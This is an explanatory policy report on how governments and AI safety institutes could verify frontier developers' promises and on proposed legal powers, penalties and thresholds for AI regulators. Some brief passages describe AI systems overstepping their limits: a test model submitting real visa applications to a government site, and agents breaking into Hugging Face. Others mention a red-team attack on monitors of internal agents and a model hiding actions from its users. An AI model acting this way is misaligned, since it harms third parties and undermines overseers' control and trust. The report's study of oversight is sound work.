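The 10,000 figure comes from a single study, whose software found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure assumes nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined effort to hide one might work even for sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Outside observers would have a good chance of noticing a breach of the highest proposed limit, 10²⁷ operations, but little chance of noticing a breach of the lowest, 10²⁴. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 during training, a site with 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, and satellites cannot reliably identify a site that small. Reaching 10²⁷ would take 100,000 chips more than nine months. But a high limit may not stay useful, because better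 training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing, and a developer can also spread a run across several smaller sites.

Chip sales give another check. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips each. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI had located the data centres for only about 15% of the chips it counted, although it looked only for large, visible ones.

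Electricity records may not identify an AI data centre, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large university campus. An investigator would need the power company's cooperation to see the records. Staff might reveal a hidden site, but a small site employs few people who could do so.

These clues are more useful together than separately. For example, analysts could use a chip purchase that matches no known data centre to decide which region's satellite images to study. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, warns that researchers have proposed many verification methods but have not made clear how to combine them without creating new weaknesses. The network has little experience of this work, since its joint exercises have tested models. But any member could buy satellite images without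 asking permission, and outside observation helps the network more with this promise than with any of the others.

### No stronger model is in use inside the company

Customers, outside researchers, journalists and competitors all examine a model once its developer releases it, but they cannot examine one that only the company's own staff use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Satellites do not help, because a data centre looks the same from above whichever model it is running.

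With a company's consent, outsiders can examine part of it in detail. David Rein of the non-profit tester METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of what voluntary access can achieve. But inspecting the systems a company chose to show cannot prove that it has no stronger model. That would require an examiner who is free to follow a lead anywhere in the company, as American bank examiners can.

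Charnock and colleagues also propose that developers disclose how their internal models relate to the public ones, how the internal models score on a few public tests, and how long they work without human direction. Developers would report the test scores after every major internal update, or at least every 90 days. They would also disclose how much of the computing they use to run models goes to internal ones, as a share of the total. If that share rose sharply while the company reported no new model, an outsider would have a reason to ask questions. These disclosures would make a false statement riskier, because the company would have to keep several figures consistent with each other. But an outsider would still need access to the underlying records to confirm the disclosures.

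Employees are the most likely source of contrary evidence. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about internal models, some of which were said to be far more capable than the public ones. Such accounts can prompt an investigation, but an employee may not know about every project, and a reader cannot measure a model's capabilities from a description.

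According to Kwon and Casper, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but the law doesn't require the underlying test data or provide for independent verification. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that it is an open question whether, and how far, the European Union's AI Act applies to internal models.

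### The company reports serious incidents

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had mistakenly sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the American government between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form, but when the copy failed to load, it found and used the real form on a State Department website. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

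A developer's report of its own embarrassing mistake is good evidence about that incident, because the developer has little reason to invent it. The report is much weaker evidence that the developer reports every incident. An institute that needs a developer's consent to investigate cannot ask to examine an incident that the developer has kept secret.

A reporting law helps only if it covers the right events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified the European authorities about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, while California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The public learned of recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by developers, government testers and the companies that the developers' agents broke into.

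Those outside discoveries provide a way to estimate what share of its incidents a developer leaves unreported. If victims and researchers independently discovered ten incidents, and the developer had already reported eight of them, that would suggest it reports about 80% of its incidents. This estimate would probably be too high, because incidents that stay inside the company have no outside victims to discover them. With only ten cases, it would also be very imprecise.

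Staff at AI companies may know about incidents that no outsider could discover. Kwon and Casper found that California's law protects some employees who report problems, whereas New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in January 2026, had no such protection. Former employees of AI companies told British MPs that contracts and financial interests could discourage staff from speaking up, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. An institute can listen to whistleblowers but cannot cancel contract clauses that deter them from speaking.

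### What a refusal reveals

An institute can learn something from a developer's refusal to submit a model. The figures in this example are invented, and it uses 1,000 frontier developers, far more than exist, to make the arithmetic easier.

Suppose 1,000 developers promise to keep their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks below an agreed limit, and one in five breaks the promise. A test catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of compliant models. Testing is voluntary, so half of the developers that exceed the limit withhold their models. One in ten compliant developers also withholds its model, perhaps to protect trade secrets.

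| Group | Break the limit | Comply | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Withhold the model | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Submit it and fail | 80 | 36 | 69% |
| Submit it and pass | 20 | 684 | 3% |

Voluntary testing catches 80 of the 200 breaches, or 40%. If every developer had to submit its model, the same test would catch 160, or 80%. Improving the test alone cannot achieve this, because even a perfect test would catch only the 100 breaches in models that developers submitted voluntarily.

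A refusal raises the probability of a breach from 20% to about 56%, because developers in breach are five times as likely to refuse as compliant ones. A clean test lowers the probability to about 3%, compared with 5% if testing were compulsory. The voluntary figure is lower only because many developers in breach refuse the test, whereas under compulsory testing more of them would take it and some would pass.

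A refusal is informative only if compliant developers seldom refuse. If they withheld their models three times in ten, a refusal would raise the probability of a breach only from 20% to 29%. If a government told every developer to withhold its models, a refusal would not help tell compliant developers from those in breach, and the probability would stay at 20%. AISI may have been in roughly this position in September 2026, when, according to Business Standard, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their new models.

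### The case for the network

Supporters of the network can point out that verification and enforcement are different jobs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check nuclear material but cannot punish anyone. They report to the agency's board, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. An AI institute could likewise find the facts and leave others to decide how to respond.

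The argument holds for a submitted model, where the developer's consent gives testers most of the evidence, but it is weaker for the other promises in the table. Nuclear inspectors cannot impose penalties, but treaties give them a right to enter declared sites. AISI and CAISI have no such right at data centres. In the example, neither system punishes developers, and voluntary testing catches half as many breaches as compulsory testing solely because testers have less access.

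Supporters of voluntary testing can also use refusals as evidence. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to publicly name developers that did not submit their models for testing before release. A government could do this without a new law, and it might persuade some developers to submit their models. If developers in breach withheld their models only one time in ten, the same rate as compliant developers, voluntary testing would catch 72% of breaches.

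British ministers have named only some of the models that AISI is testing, so outsiders cannot easily tell which developers have refused. A public list of refusals would need careful handling, because 80 of the 180 developers that refuse in the example have complied with the limit. A refusal there implies a 56% chance of a breach, which is a good reason to ask questions but a poor basis for a penalty. Nobody could calculate the real probability this precisely, because the real rates of refusal are unknown.

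The network's agreed methods also make results from different countries easier to compare. If Canada can rely on a Singaporean test, the developer does not have to repeat it, and smaller institutes can work on what they know best. Common methods could also help check the promise about released models, since institutes in several countries could compare the product on sale there with the same recorded answers.

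Agreeing on methods does much less to catch developers that do not submit their models. Suppose two institutes test every submitted model in the example, make independent mistakes and flag any model that fails either test. They would catch 96 of the 200 breaches instead of 80, but would wrongly flag about 70 compliant models instead of 36. They would still miss 104 breaches, including all 100 in the models that developers withheld. If both institutes used the same method, they would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second test would add less.

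The most persuasive argument for the network is that other public bodies can act on its findings. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government said it would introduce mandatory safety requirements for frontier developers operating in Australia, with a new regulator to enforce them. A parliamentary committee then suggested that developers that train models abroad could meet the requirements through the network, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

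Under such an arrangement, a developer that refused a test could lose the right to sell in Australia. This would give it a strong reason to submit, and the share of breaches caught could rise from 40% towards 80%. But the Australian plan is still a proposal, and it would work because Australia had given a regulator legal powers. It therefore supports dividing the work between institutes and regulators more than it supports a network that relies entirely on consent.

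### The case against it

Critics of the network can argue that developers choose what the institutes see. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that if nobody can find hidden data centres, an agreement covers only the computing that its parties choose to show. The institutes likewise learn about models used inside a company, and incidents it keeps secret, only if the company chooses to disclose them.

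A developer that wants to mislead an institute can submit a weaker model and keep the stronger one for its own staff, rather than refuse the test. Suppose the 100 developers in the example that withheld a dangerous model each submitted a harmless one instead. Five would fail by mistake and 95 would pass. The chance that a developer with a clean result was in breach would rise from 3% to about 14%, and the only developers still refusing would be compliant ones. The test would be as accurate as before, but its results would no longer show much about the company. To prevent this, an institute would have to verify that the company had no stronger model, which is among the hardest promises in the table to check.

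Institutes also cannot require developers to cooperate when they follow up a suspicious result. In the example, 116 developers fail the test, including 36 whose models comply. Further tests, internal records or interviews could distinguish those 36 from the 80 in breach, but a developer can refuse all of them. Power to test only the 180 developers that withhold their models would be even more useful. It would catch 80 more breaches, bringing the total to 160, the same as testing every developer by law.

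Developers have often voluntarily helped institutes follow up on a fault, but in those cases they wanted to know about it. A developer that already knew it was in breach would not have that reason to help with a second test.

Most members depend on the American government, because most frontier developers are American. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, told CEPA that the institute's partnership with that government was "very robust". The September request tested that partnership. The administration reversed the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), so the partnership survived. But Washington decided both to make the request and to reverse it.

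Foreign institutes depend most on a developer's home government when they verify promises about what happens inside the company. That government can grant a right to enter the developer's offices, protect employees who speak out and require the company to keep incident logs. Without the US government's help, foreign institutes can check an American developer's promises only where the evidence is already outside the company. They can test products on sale in their own countries, examine models whose weights are public, buy satellite images and interview victims of incidents. These methods could reveal broken promises, but institutes could begin testing a closed model only after its release, although the testing was meant to inform that release.

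## Choices in giving an AI authority legal powers

A legislature that wanted to close these gaps would have to decide who gets the new powers, what they allow, which companies they cover and what the penalties for disobedience are. The European Union made its choices in the AI Act of 2024. By December 2026 Britain and the United States had not made theirs, but two parliamentary committees, several members of Congress and one leading developer had written detailed proposals.

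### Who should hold the powers

In its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended creating a separate statutory regulator instead of turning AISI into one. According to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would give them technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits ministers set.

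Two months earlier the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, had also asked for a new statutory body, but with much wider responsibilities. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the body would oversee the whole AI supply chain, write codes of practice, impose sanctions and hear people's concerns about how organisations use AI. It could deal with both biased recruitment tools and models that write malware. But these problems require very different skills, and a regulator responsible for thousands of ordinary products might neglect the handful of frontier developers. The committee's proposal to place lighter duties on low-risk systems would reduce this danger but not eliminate it.

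The most detailed U.S. bill relies on private firms to check AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license "independent verification organizations" and would require each of the largest developers to hire one. The verifier could see unredacted records, inspect systems and interview staff, and its work would cover models the developer uses only internally. It would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report first. The Commerce Secretary could stop a model, and the Attorney General could sue for penalties.

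In the EU, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can question a developer, test its model and fine it. Giving all these powers to one institution makes responsibility clear, because the Commission cannot blame another agency when nobody acts on a fault.

### Candour and punishment

The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, argued in 2024 that developers would no longer be candid with a tester that had the power to punish them. At present an engineer can tell AISI about a weakness that the company only half understands, and get help with it. If the same conversation could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would want to approve every message, and the testers might receive only what the law required.

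Separating the tester, AISI, from the regulator works only if the law also limits what AISI passes on. Developers would treat the two as one body if AISI had to give the regulator every finding, but the regulator would have to repeat the tests if AISI could share nothing. Parliament could choose something in between, such as requiring AISI to report only serious dangers that a developer has failed to fix by an agreed date.

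American aviation already has this kind of separation. In the 1970s pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore had NASA collect the reports and remove the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty for it. The FAA can still investigate accidents and crimes, so the leniency covers the cases where honest reports are most useful.

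Bank examiners depend less on banks' candour because they can open the files themselves. Denying an authority legal powers does not guarantee that developers will be open with it. AISI could not punish anyone in September 2026, and it still did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1. At least one developer has said it would accept a stronger authority. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

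The candour argument is therefore a good reason to keep AISI out of enforcement, but it does much less to justify having no enforcer.

### What the EU AI Office can do now

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its main powers are in four articles of the Act. It might use them if, for example, researchers reported that a model on sale in Europe hides some of its actions from its users.

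The AI Office would probably begin with Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. In this case, the Office could ask for the developer's own tests for deception.

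If the documents do not settle the matter, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can appoint outside experts and require access through the developer's usual interface or other technical means, including the source code. The article does not mention the model's weights or a right to enter the developer's offices.

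Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing documents or access, provided the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

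Four months is too short to judge how well these powers work. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before using its powers, and the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before it imposes a fine, so a disputed case could easily last longer than four months. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the European market before August 2025. The best-known contact so far, OpenAI's own report of the Hugging Face break-in, reveals little about how the Commission would treat a developer that refused to cooperate.

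### Stopping a release or a training run

Article 93 concerns models on the market and does not mention halting a training run. The FRONTIER Act goes further and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk, present or impending, that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident would also have to be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or help in making a biological weapon.

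An order would begin as provisional, normally after a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but immediately if the danger left no time. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. Before it lapsed, the Secretary could replace it with a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review the provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A bank, by contrast, can challenge a temporary order in court without waiting for a final one.

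The bill is much weaker when a danger is serious but not imminent. A developer must tell its verifier how it plans to correct each fault, and the verifier must give an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. The bill penalises a developer for refusing access or failing to reply, but it has no specific penalty for carrying on after an adverse opinion, unless the developer also breaks its own published safety framework. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers and supports the bill, asked for more tools to make companies correct such faults before a catastrophe is imminent.

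Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October 2026, with a similar threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. It would require Commerce officials to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, and their involvement would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes. But a judge would depend on experts from the two sides, and the developer's experts would usually know more about the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

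On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive made a broader proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which names five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and pacing the frontier. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, with power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The last principle would let regulators block training or use when a model's abilities passed set thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains. Regulators would not need to show that a disaster was imminent.

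The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a more capable model could help improve future models. Anthropic has begun its own 14-day version, which exempts safety work. An advantage of a fixed waiting period is that nobody needs to agree on how dangerous the model is. An inspector would only have to establish when training ended and what the model did afterwards. But those facts are in the company's internal records, so the rule would be nearly useless unless the inspector had a right to see them.

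The Commons committee asked for the widest powers. Its regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. The committee did not propose a numerical threshold such as 50 deaths. It listed the lack of agreed definitions of unacceptable harm first among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, and ministers would have to supply those definitions. A vague threshold would let the regulator act early, but it would also make it easier for a developer to persuade a court that the regulator had acted unfairly.

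A company must also be able to obey an order to stop. For this reason, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to suspend or shut down those systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

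### Which developers to cover

Most of these texts identify frontier developers by the computing used to train a model, the company's finances, or both. Obernolte and Trahan first published their ideas in June 2026 as a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) gives the draft's revenue threshold as $500 million. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed to cover models capable of causing catastrophe, with revenue and spending thresholds to identify the largest developers. The Decoder reports the computing and revenue figures.

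A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, relies on computing power alone. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy that would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request.

| Text | Training compute (operations) | Money |
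|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission | None |
| June 2026 House draft | Frontier models | Revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
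| Anthropic's June framework | 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million, or high spending |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ | None |

Under the FRONTIER Act, only a "very large" developer needs a licensed verifier. A "large" developer must publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the framework, and send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Any company that trains a frontier model must publish a report on the model by the time it releases it. The company must also report a critical safety incident, such as theft of the weights or loss of control of the model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened.

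Because the bill requires both high revenue and high spending, it could miss a dangerous company. Suppose a start-up spends $12 billion in three years on a model that it uses only for its own research and never sells. With no revenue, the start-up would not count even as a "large" developer, so it would need neither an auditor nor a verifier. The Commerce Secretary could still stop the model in an emergency, but would have few ways to learn about it beforehand. Requiring either high revenue or high spending, as Anthropic's framework does, would close this gap.

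The Under Secretary may also raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could eventually exempt models as capable as those it covers today. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only with Congress's approval. The European Commission has the most freedom, because it can designate a model that falls below the EU's threshold if the model is capable enough.

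### What a fine would cost a large developer

Take a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover that breaks a rule for 60 days.

| Text | Maximum penalty | Share of annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 House draft, one violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties ($1 million a day) | $60 million | 0.12% |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order ($10 million a day) | $600 million | 1.2% |
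| EU AI Act, Article 101 (3% of turnover) | $1.5 billion | 3% |

The company takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. If the June draft's penalty applied once to the whole breach, a manager could treat it as a minor expense. The FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation, which makes a long breach much more expensive. The ordinary penalty would still take 1,500 days, more than four years, to reach the EU's maximum.

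These are maximums, and the Commission must base a fine on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Under the FRONTIER Act, a person who wilfully violates an emergency order could also go to prison for up to ten years, a sanction the AI Act lacks. An executive may fear prison more than a fine the company would pay.

If Congress set fines as a percentage of revenue, it would not have to revise them as companies grow. Anthropic's June framework also ties penalties to global annual revenue and increases them for repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). But a fixed fine of 3% of revenue is little threat to a well-financed laboratory with hardly any sales. The EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million, which helps only slightly when a company has raised billions.

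### Deadlines, assessors and staff

Even a clear legal power can fail if the agency lacks the staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which CAISI must evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If CAISI had the staff to finish only four evaluations in a quarter and developers submitted seven models, three could legally be released without a completed evaluation.

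Without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold back harmless products for months. As a compromise, the law could set a deadline but let the agency extend it if it gives written reasons or if the developer provided access late. Charging developers for each evaluation would let the agency hire more testers when submissions increased.

Private verifiers would add capacity, but they hardly exist yet. The FRONTIER Act therefore delays the duty to hire one until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier able to do the work. If no qualified firm applies, the duty never begins. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government team might assess them faster. The market would also work poorly with so few customers, because a verifier with two clients would lose half its business if it offended one.

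Under the bill, the developer would choose its own verifier, which would give it an incentive to pick a lenient one. Suppose there are three licensed verifiers, and each has a 70% chance of failing a company whose safeguards are poor. If the government assigns one at random, the company has a 30% chance of passing. If the company can find out how all three would judge it before hiring one, and they judge independently, it has about a 66% chance of finding one that will pass it. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before 2008, when the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities.

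Fathom's answer is to judge verifiers by their results. Under the bill, the government must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to check an earlier one. Both measures help, but they depend on officials noticing that a favourable report was wrong, and very large accidents are too rare to expose a lenient verifier quickly. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be strict. A simpler remedy, based on Britain's skilled-person rule, would be to let the regulator appoint the verifier and have the developer pay.

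Anthropic's October draft would also let companies pay their evaluators directly, provided that the payment did not depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that this creates a conflict of interest. It does. Banning payment by results deals with the crudest form of the problem, but evaluators may still favor a company because they hope to be hired again the next year, and that incentive is harder to remove.

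In June, J.B. Branch, AI policy counsel at the American consumer group Public Citizen, said of the House draft that without federal workers to enforce it, the law would be "just words on paper". The FRONTIER Act charges large developers a fee, but the fee covers only the cost of registering them. The officials who license verifiers, read their reports and prepare emergency orders would depend on the annual budget, as CAISI does now.

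### Capture, newcomers and the states

Some critics worry more about whom an AI regulator would serve. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. He also thinks that rules designed around laboratories with many lawyers would help those laboratories keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

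The text of any law should address his first point, and the FRONTIER Act partly does. It requires written reasons for a final order, notice to Congress and eventual review by a court. It also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would place a new limit on the government as well as give it a new power. In June 2026, when no such procedure existed for AI, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Under the Act, an administration could still try to restrict a model on other grounds, such as export control.

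The point about newcomers is weaker for these bills. A company that has spent $1 billion on developing AI can probably afford an annual audit, and smaller companies are exempt from most of the duties. Delay could hurt a young company more than paperwork would, because the company may have only one product and investors waiting for it. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules could expose companies' trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act lets developers impose reasonable security rules on verifiers and redact the public versions of reports.

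Federal proposals also face opposition because they would limit state laws. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, and the FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on developers in disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Companies fairly complain about having to meet different rules in each state, but if Congress displaced the state laws and then failed to pay for federal enforcement, developers could end up with less supervision than before. Amodei now proposes a federal minimum that states could exceed, with companies liable in court for harm even when they have followed the rules.

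### The position in Washington

President Trump opposes compulsory rules. On 14 September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax. He has argued that strict rules would let China catch up. His administration's alternatives are a voluntary testing procedure and the White House Accord.

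A serious objection to regulation is that a law that slowed only American developers could let others, including China, take the lead. Amodei responds by proposing to combine regulation with tighter controls on China's access to chips and remote computing, so that American companies keep enough of a lead to be careful. His plan depends on those controls working. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his outline also met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

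Some of that criticism came from people who want much stricter limits on AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who is preparing a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently. The AI blogger thezvi calls Anthropic's own idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In these critics' view, a regulator that licenses or paces dangerous development would still be permitting it.

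None of the American bills had become law by the start of December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in July the House Science Committee passed eleven bills containing most of the June draft, but that none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act was with a different committee, Energy and Commerce, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

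Instead, the partnership behind the bill began to break down. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

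Any bill that does not pass by early January will lapse when the current Congress ends. Democrats will then control the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, which makes Trahan's version more likely to pass, though not certain to. If every Democrat voted in favour, the bill would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. It would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto by Trump, which takes two-thirds of each chamber.

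In Britain neither committee can pass a law. The business committee wants the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, but ministers may decline.

### When the developer is abroad

A British act would work best on what happens in Britain. A regulator could forbid the sale of an untested model to British customers, fine a company that sold it anyway, and question staff in a British office. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the regulator would have more direct power over it than over Anthropic or OpenAI.

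A British AI regulator could not send inspectors into a data centre in Texas without permission from the owner or help from the American government, and it could not make a company in California stop a training run. It could threaten to close the British market, but the company might accept that loss, since Britain is a small part of the world market and being first with a new model can be worth more. American courts are generally unwilling to collect another government's fines, so the regulator could be sure of collecting them only from money and property that the company keeps in Britain.

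The EU has the same problem but a larger market. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU to deal with the authorities. The Commission therefore usually has a contact in the EU, and it can block sales of the model there. It would find it much harder to act against a model that an American company never sells in Europe, even though such a model, if it escaped from the company's laboratory, could reach European computers within seconds.

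Governments can also make conflicting demands of a developer. If Britain had required Anthropic and OpenAI to submit their models in September 2026, and the White House had still asked them to wait, each company would have had to offend one government or delay its British release. A British law would have given the companies a stronger argument against the American request, but it would not have guaranteed AISI access to the models. No national law could recall weights that a developer had already published.

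### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed an international agreement on AI safety, which he calls the Manchester Compact. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants the group's leaders to agree the compact at their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

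The account from 10 Downing Street lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also serve the public good and stay out of the wrong hands. AISI is to publish proposed international standards for discussion before a G20 meeting in Miami.

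The second and third guardrails matter most to countries without frontier developers. If the United States agreed to them and passed a law to implement them, an American authority could enter places that a British regulator cannot, and share what it found. The G20 also includes China, which is not a member of the network of institutes. A G20 agreement would therefore cover the home governments of most frontier developers and address more of the problem than any single national law.

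These are still only aims. G20 leaders usually issue political declarations that no court enforces, and the American government opposes compulsory rules at home. The business committee asked ministers to publish their objectives for the presidency within three months, to assess the options for a binding treaty, and not to let the negotiations delay British legislation.

The compact would be stronger if governments could join only after giving one of their authorities the power to compel evidence, including on behalf of other members. Securities regulators already apply this kind of entry test, and AISI would fail it under current law.
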